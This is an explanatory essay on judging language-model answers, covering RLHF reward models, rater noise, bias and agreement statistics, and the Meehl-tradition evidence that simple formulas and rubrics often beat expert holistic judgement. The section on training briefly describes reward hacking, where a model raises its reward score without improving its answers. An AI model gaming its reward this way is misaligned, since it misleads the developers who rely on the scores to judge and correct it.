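# When human raters are worse than simple rules at judging model answers

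## What are raters asked to judge, and how can their judgement be wrong?

Companies that build large language models, which are programs that produce text, rely on people called raters to judge how good that text is. Raters include crowd workers, ordinary users, and professionals such as lawyers and doctors. Developers use their verdicts to train models and to test whether one model answers better than another. Many of these verdicts are holistic judgements, meaning that the rater reads the answer and reports an overall impression, with no fixed procedure for weighing one merit against another. Psychologists have studied this sort of judgement for seventy years and have usually found that a simple formula, given the same facts, does at least as well as the expert. Whether this finding applies to model answers depends on what raters do and what counts as a mistake.

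### From one pick to a trained model

After its first round of training, on a huge body of text, a language model can only continue a passage. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model at this stage. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush, then continues with other politicians, executive orders and calendar trivia. Later training turns such a model into an assistant that answers and stops. One part of that training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses raters' judgements.

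*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), follows a single case from PRISM, a public dataset of people's conversations with language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

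One pick is worth very little. Developers collect a great many and fit a second model to them, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number $r$. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

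If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater picks the first is 50%. If the first scores one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual picks as probable as possible. Only the difference between scores affects the prediction, so adding ten to every score changes no predictions, and a score of 3.2 has no meaning by itself. Developers typically build the reward model by replacing a language model's last layer with one that outputs a number. The reward model can then score answers that no rater has seen.

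In the last step, the original model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model is an imperfect copy of raters' preferences, unrestrained training can exploit its flaws and raise the score without improving the answers, which is called reward hacking. To limit this, developers subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts away from its starting point.

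The record captures little of the rater's reasoning. GPT-4's answer named a different man, but it was also longer, used full sentences and included a caveat. A rater who knew the fact and a rater who merely liked the fuller reply would have left the same record. The reward model fits whatever separates chosen answers from rejected ones across the whole dataset, so if raters tend to prefer long answers, length becomes part of the reward.

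RLHF is now only one part of this later training. Lambert discusses it alongside imitation of good example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model by checking whether its answers are correct. Human judgements matter most when answers can't be checked this way.

### Forms of judgement

The simplest task is to give an overall rating. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowd workers scored answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. PRISM's participants rated answers on a slider from 1 to 100, with the numbers hidden so that they would not fix on a round figure.

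In a pairwise comparison, raters only choose the better of two answers. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) also describes projects in which raters ranked a whole group of answers, or scored six or more from 1 to 5 and then ranked them all. Developers often reduce the results to pairs of one chosen and one rejected answer, so a slight preference counts the same as a strong one.

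A rubric is a list of requirements written in advance, with points for each. For a legal memo, it might give two points for finding the right statute and one for stating the filing deadline, and take one off for citing an invented case. Adding up the points is mechanical combination, which means applying a fixed rule. But a person still has to decide whether the memo meets each requirement, so a rubric breaks the judging into smaller questions without removing it.

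A model grader is a language model that judges answers in place of a human rater. Like a human rater, it can give an overall rating, compare a pair of answers or work through a rubric.

Raters must rely on cues, which are pieces of evidence that bear on the verdict, such as a cited source, the answer's length or a confident tone. Some cues can be read at a glance, while others take work to assess. Hosking and colleagues note that a single overall score doesn't show how a rater weighed these cues against each other, and that raters look for shortcuts, which leads them to favour fluency over factual accuracy.

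### Noise, bias and agreement

Suppose a model's answer about a mortgage confidently states a wrong interest figure and deserves 40 points out of 100. Four raters give it 50, 50, 70 and 70. Their average is 60, which is 20 points too high. This error in a consistent direction is called bias. Each score is also 10 points above or below the raters' average, and this unwanted scatter is called noise. The average squared error is 500, which equals the bias squared plus the noise squared, $20^2 + 10^2$. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Nesterak that he treats bias and noise as equivalent sources of error because of this formula.

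If we didn't know that the answer deserves 40, we could still see the scatter in the four scores, but not the bias. Kahneman's "noise audit" measures this scatter by having several people who do the same job judge the same case, so nobody needs to know the correct answer. In one such audit, of insurance underwriters, executives expected differences of about 10% and found about 55%. Adding more raters of the same kind wouldn't correct the bias in the mortgage score, because their average would converge on 60.

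Reliability is how closely repeated judgements agree, and validity is how well they measure what they are meant to measure. Noise lowers reliability. If four raters all gave the mortgage answer 60, their ratings would be perfectly reliable but still wrong by 20 points.

Real ratings can be very unreliable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found a PRISM participant who scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. That case is extreme, and a greeting gives a rater almost nothing to judge. But in a fifth of 683 pairs of near-identical items, each pair rated by the same person, the two scores differed by 15 points or more. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, measured how consistent scores were across different raters, on a scale where 1 would mean that all the variation in scores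 came from the answers themselves. For written answers, a single rater's score had a reliability of 0.24, while the average of about nine raters' scores had a reliability of 0.74.

An experiment by Hosking and colleagues tested whether an assured tone, like that of the mortgage answer, biases raters. They gave models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, had crowd workers mark factual errors, and checked a subset of 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowd workers missed errors in general, and missed more when the tone was assertive. The researchers concede that their own marks are an imperfect standard, but comparing the two sets of marks still shows which way the crowd workers erred.

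Raters can each be consistent and still interpret a criterion differently. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Asking the same raters again will not expose this problem.

Noise and bias can also be linked. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings on a 100-point scale, the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. Dropping the highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The remaining raters could still be wrong, since a rater who marks everything as maximally harmful is perfectly consistent.

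Researchers often report agreement as a percentage, which flatters raters because some agreement comes from luck. Kappa corrects for this. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through two obstetricians who each sort 20 fetal heart recordings into normal and abnormal and agree on 17 of them, or 85%. One calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%. Two people sorting at random in those proportions would agree $0.30 \times 0.45 + 0.70 \times 0.55$, or 52%, of the time. Kappa is the share of the remaining room that the pair actually filled:

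$$\kappa = \frac{0.85-0.52}{1-0.52} \approx 0.69$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when one verdict is very common. Two graders who each pass 95% of answers at random will agree about 90% of the time, but their kappa will be zero. If they instead flip coins to choose between two answers, they will agree 50% of the time. Broukhim and colleagues cite earlier studies in which raters agreed 63% of the time on helpfulness and harmlessness and 73–77% on summaries. With chance agreement at 50%, those figures give kappas of roughly 0.26 and 0.5.

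Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. If raters and an exam each rank five models, it is +1 when the orders are the same, −1 when they are exactly reversed, and near 0 when they are unrelated. If the orders differ only by a swap of the top two models and a swap of the bottom two, Spearman's, the common version, is 0.8. Rank correlation ignores how far apart the models are, and it is coarse for short lists. With three items and no ties, Spearman's can take only four values, and swapping two neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.5.

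### Fact, professional quality and liking

All of this presupposes something that the rater is trying to get right, and what that is varies from one judgement to the next.

Raters are sometimes asked to judge a checkable fact, such as whether a calculation is correct or whether Ramaphosa was the president when the user asked. Here a rater can plainly be worse than a rule, because researchers can check the answer, for example with a calculator or a test program, and count the rater's mistakes.

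At the other end, users judge which reply they like. Lambert imagines someone panicking about a presentation the next day who gets two replies. One bluntly tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, and the other gives much the same advice more warmly. A user who likes the warm reply cannot be mistaken about liking it. Differences between users aren't noise either, because noise is *unwanted* variation, and Kahneman's own example of welcome variation is disagreement among film reviewers. A rule can still beat a rater, but only at predicting preferences. It may better predict what other people will like, which is in effect what developers ask of raters they hire to shape a product for the public. It may also better predict what the rater would prefer on reflection. Ghafouri and colleagues report that one rater scored the same neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 points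 on one occasion and 54 on another. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, and the score probably depended on which reading came to mind, so it is hard to call either score that person's considered preference.

Judgements of professional quality, such as whether a legal brief is well argued or a treatment plan is sound, fall between questions of fact and questions of taste. Experts can get them wrong. For example, a lawyer who admires a brief that misses the decisive argument has made an error. But there is no answer key, so the claim that raters do worse than a rule is more open to dispute here than it is for arithmetic.

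Many answers involve all three. Advice on a medicine, for example, includes a dose, a decision about what to ask the patient first, and a tone. A single overall score combines these, and nobody records how much each one counted.

### Comparing methods without an answer key

To show that a formula beats an expert, a researcher needs an outcome measure, meaning an independent fact to check both against. Forecasts eventually have one, because the event either happens or doesn't, but professional quality often has none. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that abstract qualities in general have no directly observable, universally agreed labels to check a measurement against. They advise researchers to define a quality before arguing over how to measure it, and then to gather several kinds of evidence that the measurement is valid.

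Comparisons between methods of judging have a circularity problem. If researchers treat the rubric total as the true quality, rubrics win by construction, and if they use senior experts' overall impressions, the method that most resembles those impressions wins. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *JudgmentBench* that each method is itself a definition of quality, so it cannot also be the standard for its rivals. They identify three substitutes that researchers use for an independent standard.

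Agreement between raters is the easiest evidence to collect, because it only requires a second opinion. If raters disagree widely, the method is probably not measuring much. High agreement is weaker evidence that the method works, because raters may all be responding to the same surface cue. The four mortgage raters would have agreed more if the confident tone had misled them all equally.

Researchers can also check judgements against outside indicators, as they have in mathematics education by comparing comparative judgements of students' work with ordinary examination marks. The obvious indicator for a legal brief, whether its side won, is a poor one because strong briefs lose on bad facts and weak ones win when the law is plainly on their side. Yang and colleagues conclude that a method might predict court results well because it picks up the strength of the case, or predict them badly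 and still measure the quality of the brief.

The remaining substitute is to create answers that differ in quality and see which judging method recovers the intended order. JudgmentBench does this by instructing a model to write legal work at three levels. The intended order doesn't depend on either judging method, but the test works only if the instructions produced the intended difference in quality and little else. If the answers meant to be better are also longer, a rater who prefers long answers will tend to put them in the right order, and the method will look valid even though it measured length.

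## How do experts compare with formulas when both see the same facts?

Parole gave researchers an early chance to test experts against a formula, because a parole board eventually learns whether a man it released broke his parole, whereas nobody can look up whether a legal brief was well argued. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons. He listed 21 facts about each man, such as his age, his offence and whether he had held a job. He gave each man 1 point for every favourable fact and added up the points. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

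Prison psychiatrists had made predictions too. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives the results for two of them, next to a rule that predicted success for anyone with ten points or more:

| | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's points | 86% | 51% |

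The psychiatrists also had an advantage that isn't reflected in these figures. They could mark a man as uncertain, and often did, while the points gave a prediction for everyone. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, give a slightly different account, in which three psychiatrists were slightly better than the points at predicting success but far worse at predicting failure. In both accounts, trained psychiatrists predicted little or no better than a sum that a clerk could do.

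### Meehl's question

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with formulas. He considered decisions with a few possible outcomes and a fixed set of data about each case. He asked whether an expert who weighs the data in their head predicts the outcome more accurately, on average over many cases, than a rule built from how past cases turned out.

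Experts and formulas can use the same kinds of evidence but combine it differently. A formula can include an interviewer's impression of a prisoner, and a psychologist can weigh test scores by intuition. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) sets out the conditions for a fair test. The expert and the formula should have exactly the same data, and researchers shouldn't judge a formula on the cases they used to tune it, because it will partly fit chance features of those cases.

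Researchers often gave experts more information than the formula used. In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted students' grades from an aptitude test and their high-school record. The counsellors had both, plus personality and interest inventories, further tests, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

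In all the studies Meehl reviewed, the formula did at least as well as the experts. He had originally counted one study as favoring the experts, but a later check of its statistics showed that the experts and the formula had tied.

### Counting the studies

In the best-known tally since then, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues collected 136 studies containing 617 comparisons of expert and formula predictions about health and human behaviour. The experts ranged from people with no experience to medical specialists, and the formulas ranged from a cut-off on a single test to early artificial intelligence. For each study, they took the median gap between expert and formula, and called the result a clear win if that gap was at least as large as the difference between 50% and 60% accuracy.

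By that standard the formula clearly won in 64 studies, the two were close in another 64, and the experts clearly won in eight. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Other analyses of the same studies gave the formula a clear win in as few as 33% of them and the experts in as many as 16%. Grove and Meehl argue that a tie should count for the formula because formulas are usually cheaper. That is reasonable when a formula already exists, but less so when somebody has to build one.

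Grove and Meehl report that experience made little or no difference to how well experts did against the formula. Experience does help somewhat when clinicians are compared with each other. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project: Effects of Experience on Judgment Accuracy* pooled 75 studies of 4,607 clinicians and found that the more experienced ones were more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. If accuracy follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen experienced clinician would be more accurate than a randomly chosen inexperienced one about 53% of the time.

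Grove and colleagues also found that experts did relatively worse when the evidence included a clinical interview. In a Pennsylvania parole study that Dawes and colleagues describe, interviewers rated each prisoner's prospects, and the parole board followed their recommendation in all but one of 743 cases. No rating had a correlation above 0.06 with any outcome over the next year, which is almost none. A formula using three facts from the file (the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent breaches of prison rules) reached 0.22, which is better but still a poor forecast.

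The eight studies that the experts won had nothing obvious in common, although Grove and Meehl had hoped to find a field where experts reliably do better. They attributed these results to chance and to the extra information that experts often had. Dawes and colleagues see some exceptions in medicine. In one, a specialist who had examined intensive-care patients predicted better than a severity score called APACHE-II, which didn't include what the specialist had seen at the bedside. A later version, APACHE-III, beat doctors' judgement.

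Later reviews mostly agree. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies comparing mental-health practitioners' predictions with statistical ones. Recht reports that 52% of the 48 comparisons favoured statistical methods, 38% were about equal and 10% favoured the practitioners.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) covers hiring and university admissions, using 25 samples from 17 studies. It reports correlations between predictions and later outcomes. The formulas get a range because weights tuned on one group of applicants work less well on the next. The lower figure is for an employer who applies the weights from one group unchanged to new people, and the higher figure is for an employer who has refined them with plenty of data.

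| Outcome | Experts | Formula, lower estimate | Formula, higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Advancement at work | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Performance in training | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Grades | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Other academic success | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

The formula's lead over the experts is large for job performance, but for two of the outcomes the lower estimate shows no lead. The training figures come from only 188 people. Before any correction for tuning, the experts did better than the formula in only one of the 25 samples, in which faculty members rated 38 graduate students.

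These findings have had little effect on how professionals work. In *Clinicians' practices and attitudes toward depression assessment*, a 2026 survey, about 10% of clinicians reported combining evidence statistically, while 80% relied on experience and judgement.

### Were the contests fair?

The psychologist Robert Holt, who defended clinical judgement, complained from the 1950s onwards that the early reviews compared good statistics with clinicians working under bad conditions. Researchers had asked clinicians to predict outcomes they didn't usually deal with, such as college grades, and given them no chance to study what led to success. The people who built the formulas often had records of past outcomes to learn from.

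This complaint is only partly right. Burgess didn't tune any weights, but counted factors that experts considered favourable or unfavourable. The experts in Kuncel and colleagues' studies knew the jobs and organisations in question, and often had more information than the formula used. But where only the formula's builder had past outcomes, the formula wins partly because of those outcomes, and not only because of how the expert combined the evidence.

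Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues recently made a version of this complaint about predictions of violence and other crime. They examined earlier reviews that had favoured structured risk assessments over unstructured judgement, and found that none had compared the two directly. Two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious flaws. Many used legal decisions as a stand-in for experts' predictions, although a judge may release someone for reasons unrelated to risk.

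The group then made the missing comparison in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025). They registered their plan in advance and included only studies that tested both methods directly, finding 31 that covered 45,673 judgements. The tools' total scores predicted violent, sexual and general offending better than unstructured judgement did, even after the researchers allowed for flaws in the studies. This matters for judging model answers because the tools typically work like rubrics.

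Some comparisons are still close, even with modern methods. In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* (2024), clinicians predicted whether patients in treatment for self-injury would stop. They were right 63% of the time, and a random forest, a statistical model made of many decision trees, was right 67% of the time. The trial was too small to show whether the model was really more accurate. Adding the clinicians' predictions to the model didn't improve its accuracy.

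### The professor with the broken leg

The best-known objection to formulas, which Meehl himself raised, is that an expert should be able to overrule a formula after noticing a rare fact it leaves out. Suppose a sociologist has an equation that gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, then learns that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. It would be absurd to stick with 84%. Broken legs are too rare for anyone to have included them in the equation, but there are many different rare facts, and together they might affect a lot of cases.

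Grove and Meehl reply with arithmetic. Take 100 yes-or-no predictions in which the expert follows the formula 80 times and overrules it 20 times. In the 80, both have the same number of hits. In the 20, exactly one of them is right each time. If the expert is right in 12 of these, the formula is right in eight, and the expert finishes four hits ahead. So an expert who is usually right when overruling the formula must beat it overall. Since experts usually fail to beat the formula, they can't usually be right when they disagree with it. (In the many studies that ended in a near tie, the same arithmetic implies that the disagreements did little harm and little good.)

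Grove and Meehl admit that the arithmetic combines two kinds of disagreement. An expert who disagrees with the formula may have spotted a real broken leg, or may just be weighing the ordinary facts badly or inconsistently. Some overrides could be good even if the bad ones outweigh them in the totals. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two, and they called for one. In the meantime, they advised experts to overrule a formula only for a very clear reason.

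The hip cast meets that standard because anyone can see it and nobody doubts that it limits a person's ability to go out. Other people can't observe a parole officer's sense that a prisoner has reformed, and it's unclear how well that sense predicts what the prisoner will do. The same test makes sense for model answers. If a rubric gives a legal memo a high score and a rater discovers that its main precedent doesn't exist, the rater should overrule the score. A vague feeling that the memo is unconvincing is a much weaker reason to do so.

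Dawes and colleagues describe a few experiments in which people saw a formula's verdict and were free to override it. In one, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people to pick which of two baseball players had won a "most valuable player" award. They told everyone, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew less, apparently because they used the rule less often. On average, both groups did worse than the rule alone. This is a reason to be cautious about overriding a formula, but a baseball quiz is very different from reviewing a medical answer, and few such experiments existed at the time.

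### Does scoring by averages settle the result in advance?

Recht accepts the evidence but thinks the comparison is unfair, because he argues that a statistical rule wins almost by definition when predictions are scored by their average accuracy.

His argument goes as follows. For each person $i$, someone makes a prediction $p_i$, and the outcome $y_i$ is later either 1 (say, a new offence) or 0. A penalty $S(p_i, y_i)$ measures how bad the prediction was. The average penalty over $N$ people is

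$$S_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i S(p_i, y_i)$$

Under Meehl's rules, a prediction can depend only on the recorded data, $x$. Two people with identical data must therefore get the same prediction, $p(x)$. Now sort everyone into groups with identical data. If $n_x$ people have data $x$, and a fraction $q_x$ of them offend, the average becomes

$$S_{\text{avg}} = \sum_x \frac{n_x}{N}\Big[q_x\,S(p(x),1) + (1-q_x)\,S(p(x),0)\Big]$$

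We can get the lowest total by minimising the bracket for each group separately. Apart from the prediction, the bracket depends on the people only through $q_x$, the group's offending rate. So the best prediction for anyone in the group depends only on that rate and the choice of penalty. If the penalty is the squared error, $(p-y)^2$, the best prediction is $q_x$.

Suppose 100 prisoners have identical files, and 30 of them will offend again. If we only count correct predictions, the best policy is to predict that none will, which is right 70 times. Now suppose an expert knows the 30% rate and tries to pick out the 30 offenders, but has no information beyond the files. On average, the expert will correctly pick 9 of the 30 offenders and correctly clear 49 of the 70 others. That makes 58 correct predictions, 12 fewer than the best policy, because the expert treated identical cases differently.

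Recht calls this metrical determinism, meaning that the choice of measure determines the best way to decide. He quotes the end of Meehl's book, "always the actuary will have the final word", and replies that we don't have to accept it.

The algebra is right, but it doesn't guarantee that experts will lose to formulas in practice, so their poor record is a finding about people. The algebra describes the best possible rule, which someone could work out only after seeing all the outcomes. A real formula may not come close to that rule, and there was no special reason to expect that Burgess's would, since it gave every factor one point. Experts can also learn the rates and use them. Finally, the algebra assumes that both sides have the same data. Someone with useful extra information can beat the best rule that lacks it, and in most of Grove and colleagues' studies the experts did have extra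 information, yet they rarely beat the formulas.

Grove and Meehl argue that group statistics should inform decisions about individuals, though some clinicians object that such statistics are irrelevant to a unique person. They give the example of a dictator who forces you to play Russian roulette and choose between a six-chamber revolver with one bullet and one with five bullets. You will play only once, so no average is involved, but you would still want the gun with one bullet.

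Recht has a different worry, which I think is harder to dismiss. A doctor or a judge often considers benefits that the score leaves out. A penalty can reflect some of these, for example by treating a dangerous drug dose as a hundred times worse than a clumsy sentence, and the derivation would still hold. But somebody has to choose the penalties in advance, and the mathematics doesn't determine what they should be. Average accuracy is a natural goal for developers, who feed thousands of raters' verdicts into a reward model or a test score. It is less obviously enough for a hospital deciding whether to act on one answer.

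### Where the finding stops

Meehl's result applies to questions with a short list of possible answers. Recht notes that Meehl considered clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended ones. Luchins (2012), in *Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge*, similarly criticises the studies for isolating single decisions with a few options from everyday practice. A clinician's bigger problem is often recognising that there is a decision to make and working out how to frame it. Choosing the better of two model answers is the kind of question Meehl had in mind, unlike explaining what is wrong with an answer or noticing that the user should have asked something else.

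Kuncel and colleagues conclude that experts are good at collecting information and should focus on that, leaving a formula to combine it. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2023) notes that several scholars have proposed a similar division of labour, in which people choose the variables and models combine them. Some of the most striking results in favour of formulas relied on experts' own impressions. In 1941 Wittman predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy, using a 30-item scale based on their histories and psychiatric examinations. Many of the items were highly interpretive. The scale identified 90% of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatric staff's overall predictions identified 52%.

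Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, then usually fatal, separates the two jobs even more clearly. Pathologists looked at biopsy slides and rated nine features of each, along with its overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relationship to how long patients lived, but a formula that combined the same pathologists' nine ratings did predict survival, though modestly. The pathologists had seen something useful in the slides but lost it when they combined their observations in their heads. The formula still needed their ratings, just as a rubric needs someone to read the answer well.

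Formulas also depend on the future resembling the past. Recht points out that statistical rules become less accurate as populations change, and that technology companies constantly retrain theirs for this reason. A rule for spotting bad answers could likewise become less accurate when a new model makes different mistakes.

Finally, every study in these reviews needed a recorded outcome to measure the accuracy of the expert and the formula, although some outcomes were less objective than a parole violation. Kuncel and colleagues measured job performance by supervisors' ratings, and the therapy staff decided which of Wittman's patients had improved. When the formula beat the expert in cases like these, it better predicted someone else's judgement. The same would be true of a rubric that best predicted a senior panel's verdicts on legal memos.

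## Why do simple formulas beat experienced judges?

Einhorn's pathologists rated the features of a biopsy well enough for a formula to predict survival, yet their own overall ratings barely predicted it. They may have given the wrong features the most weight, or weighted the same features differently from one slide to the next. A judge with the wrong weights has to learn better ones, while an inconsistent judge could improve just by applying the same weights every time. Since the 1960s, researchers have separated these two faults with the lens model, which grew out of the psychologist Egon Brunswik's work.

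### The lens model

Suppose a rater scores 200 model answers for accuracy, and fact-checkers later work out what share of each answer's claims is true. The rater doesn't know that share and has to go by cues, such as whether the cited sources exist, whether the answer contradicts itself and how confident it sounds. Each cue may predict the share strongly, weakly or not at all. In Brunswik's account, the rater sees the share through these cues, as if through a lens, and judges well to the extent that their reliance on each cue matches how strongly it predicts the share.

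To measure the links, a researcher records every cue as a number and uses regression, a statistical method for finding the weights that bring a weighted sum of the cues as close as possible to some other set of numbers. Fitting the weights to the fact-checkers' results gives the best formula of this kind for predicting accuracy. Fitting them to the rater's scores gives a formula that imitates the rater. The lens model equation uses both formulas to break down the rater's success:

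$$r = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Every term is a correlation:

- $r$ is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judge's scores and the outcome.
- $R_e$ is the predictability of the outcome, meaning how closely the best formula's predictions follow it.
- $R_s$ is the judge's consistency, meaning how closely the imitation follows the judge's actual scores.
- $G$ is the quality of the judge's weights, the correlation between the imitation's predictions and the best formula's.
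- $C$ is the judge's extra knowledge. It is the correlation between the part of the outcome that the best formula misses and the part of the judge's scores that the imitation misses. It is above zero if, for example, the judge noticed something useful that nobody recorded as a cue.

Suppose a judge has $R_e = 0.7$, $G = 0.9$, $R_s = 0.7$ and $C = 0.1$. The first part of the equation is $0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.441$. Both square roots are 0.714, so the second part is $0.1 \times 0.714 \times 0.714 = 0.051$. Adding the two parts gives the judge's accuracy, about 0.49.

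If we replace the judge with the imitation, which applies the judge's own average weights the same way every time, $R_s$ becomes 1 and the second part of the equation disappears. Accuracy rises from 0.49 to $G R_e = 0.63$, even though the imitation has none of the judge's extra knowledge. The best formula would reach 0.70, which is 0.21 above the judge. Better weights account for only 0.07 of that gap. The other 0.14 is the net effect of the judge's inconsistency, which lowers accuracy by 0.19, and extra knowledge, which raises it by 0.05.

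$R_s$ measures how well a weighted sum describes the judge, so calling it consistency assumes that the judge is following a weighted sum. Someone who perfectly followed a more elaborate rule, such as ignoring the sources whenever an answer contradicts itself, would score below 1 even with no noise in their judgements. But Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reports that for many kinds of clinical judgement, a weighted sum predicts a judge's verdicts about as well as the judge's own reliability allows, so a more elaborate rule could improve those predictions only slightly.

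Researchers can only infer a human judge's use of cues from the scores, but they can inspect a language model's internal workings. *Represented but misread* (2026) therefore adds a second lens for model graders, which separates the cues a model represents internally from how it uses them to reach a verdict.

### Replacing judges with copies of themselves

Goldberg tested whether a copy beats the original. He used data from Meehl, who had asked 29 clinical psychologists to tell which of 861 patients were psychotic and which were neurotic, using each patient's 11 scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. To copy each psychologist, Goldberg found the weights on the 11 scores that best reproduced that person's ratings. He didn't use the patients' diagnoses, so each copy could contain only what the psychologist had put into the ratings.

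The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical copy's correlated 0.31. Of the 29 copies, 25 beat the psychologist they imitated, and no psychologist beat a copy by much. When Goldberg built the copies from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still beat the psychologists 72% of the time. Psychologists call this way of copying a judge bootstrapping, but it is unrelated to the statistical technique of the same name.

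Meehl had chosen the task because it should have favored human judges over a weighted sum. Clinicians believed that psychosis showed in the pattern of the scores, with the meaning of one score depending on the others. The psychologists did pick up something that their copies missed, since $C$ averaged 0.08, but this added less to their accuracy than their inconsistency took away.

Still, copying Goldberg's psychologists improved accuracy only slightly, because a copy keeps their weights, and those were the main problem. The psychologists were fairly consistent ($R_s = 0.77$), but their weights were poor ($G = 0.68$). The best formula reached an accuracy of 0.46. Compared with that, poor weights lowered the typical psychologist's accuracy by about 0.15, and inconsistency, after allowing for extra knowledge, lowered it by only about 0.03. This is the reverse of the worked example.

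Later reviews confirm that copies usually beat the judges, though usually not by much. Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, concluded that copying improves judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, compared judges with their copies on 52 tasks, from diagnosing heart disease to forecasting rain. The copies did better on 42 of them, and their average lead was 0.07. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, gathered figures from 259 tasks, mostly laboratory experiments. On average, the judges reached 0.55, their copies 0.64 and the best formulas 0.79. Researchers tested many of those formulas on the same cases they had used to fit them, which favours the formulas. Even so, poor weights seem to have reduced these judges' accuracy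 at least as much as inconsistency did.

The case for copying is weaker for experts. Karelaia and Hogarth found that copies beat novices by 0.11 on average but beat experts by only 0.01. In Kaufmann and Wittmann's main analysis the gaps were 0.12 and 0.03, but after correction for measurement error, on a slightly smaller set of tasks, experts had more to gain from copying than novices did. Experts' extra knowledge probably explains their narrow gap. $C$ averaged 0.17 for Karelaia and Hogarth's experts and 0.03 for their novices, so the experts were using information or patterns that the formulas left out. $C$ was also higher, and the copies' lead was smaller, when judges had to find the cues themselves. Raters of model answers have to do this too, because they aren't given each answer as a list of 11 scores.

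The experts in that review still fell well short of the best formulas, at 0.49 against 0.74. After adjusting for differences between tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts were more consistent than novices but no better at weighting the cues by their real importance. People's judgement improved when they were told how the cues related to the outcome. Learning only the outcome of each case didn't seem to help, and that is usually the only feedback experience provides, if any. Judges also weighted the cues less well when there were more than three, as there nearly always are in a model's answer.

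### Equal weights and random weights

If a formula that copies a judge beats the judge by being consistent, a formula with other weights might do just as well. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) describes how he and Bernard Corrigan tested this idea. For each of five sets of judgements, they drew 10,000 sets of random weights. They fixed only the direction of each cue, so that good marks, for instance, always counted in a student's favour. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the outcome. The last column is for weights tuned by regression on some cases and tested on others.

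| Prediction | Judges | Copies of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
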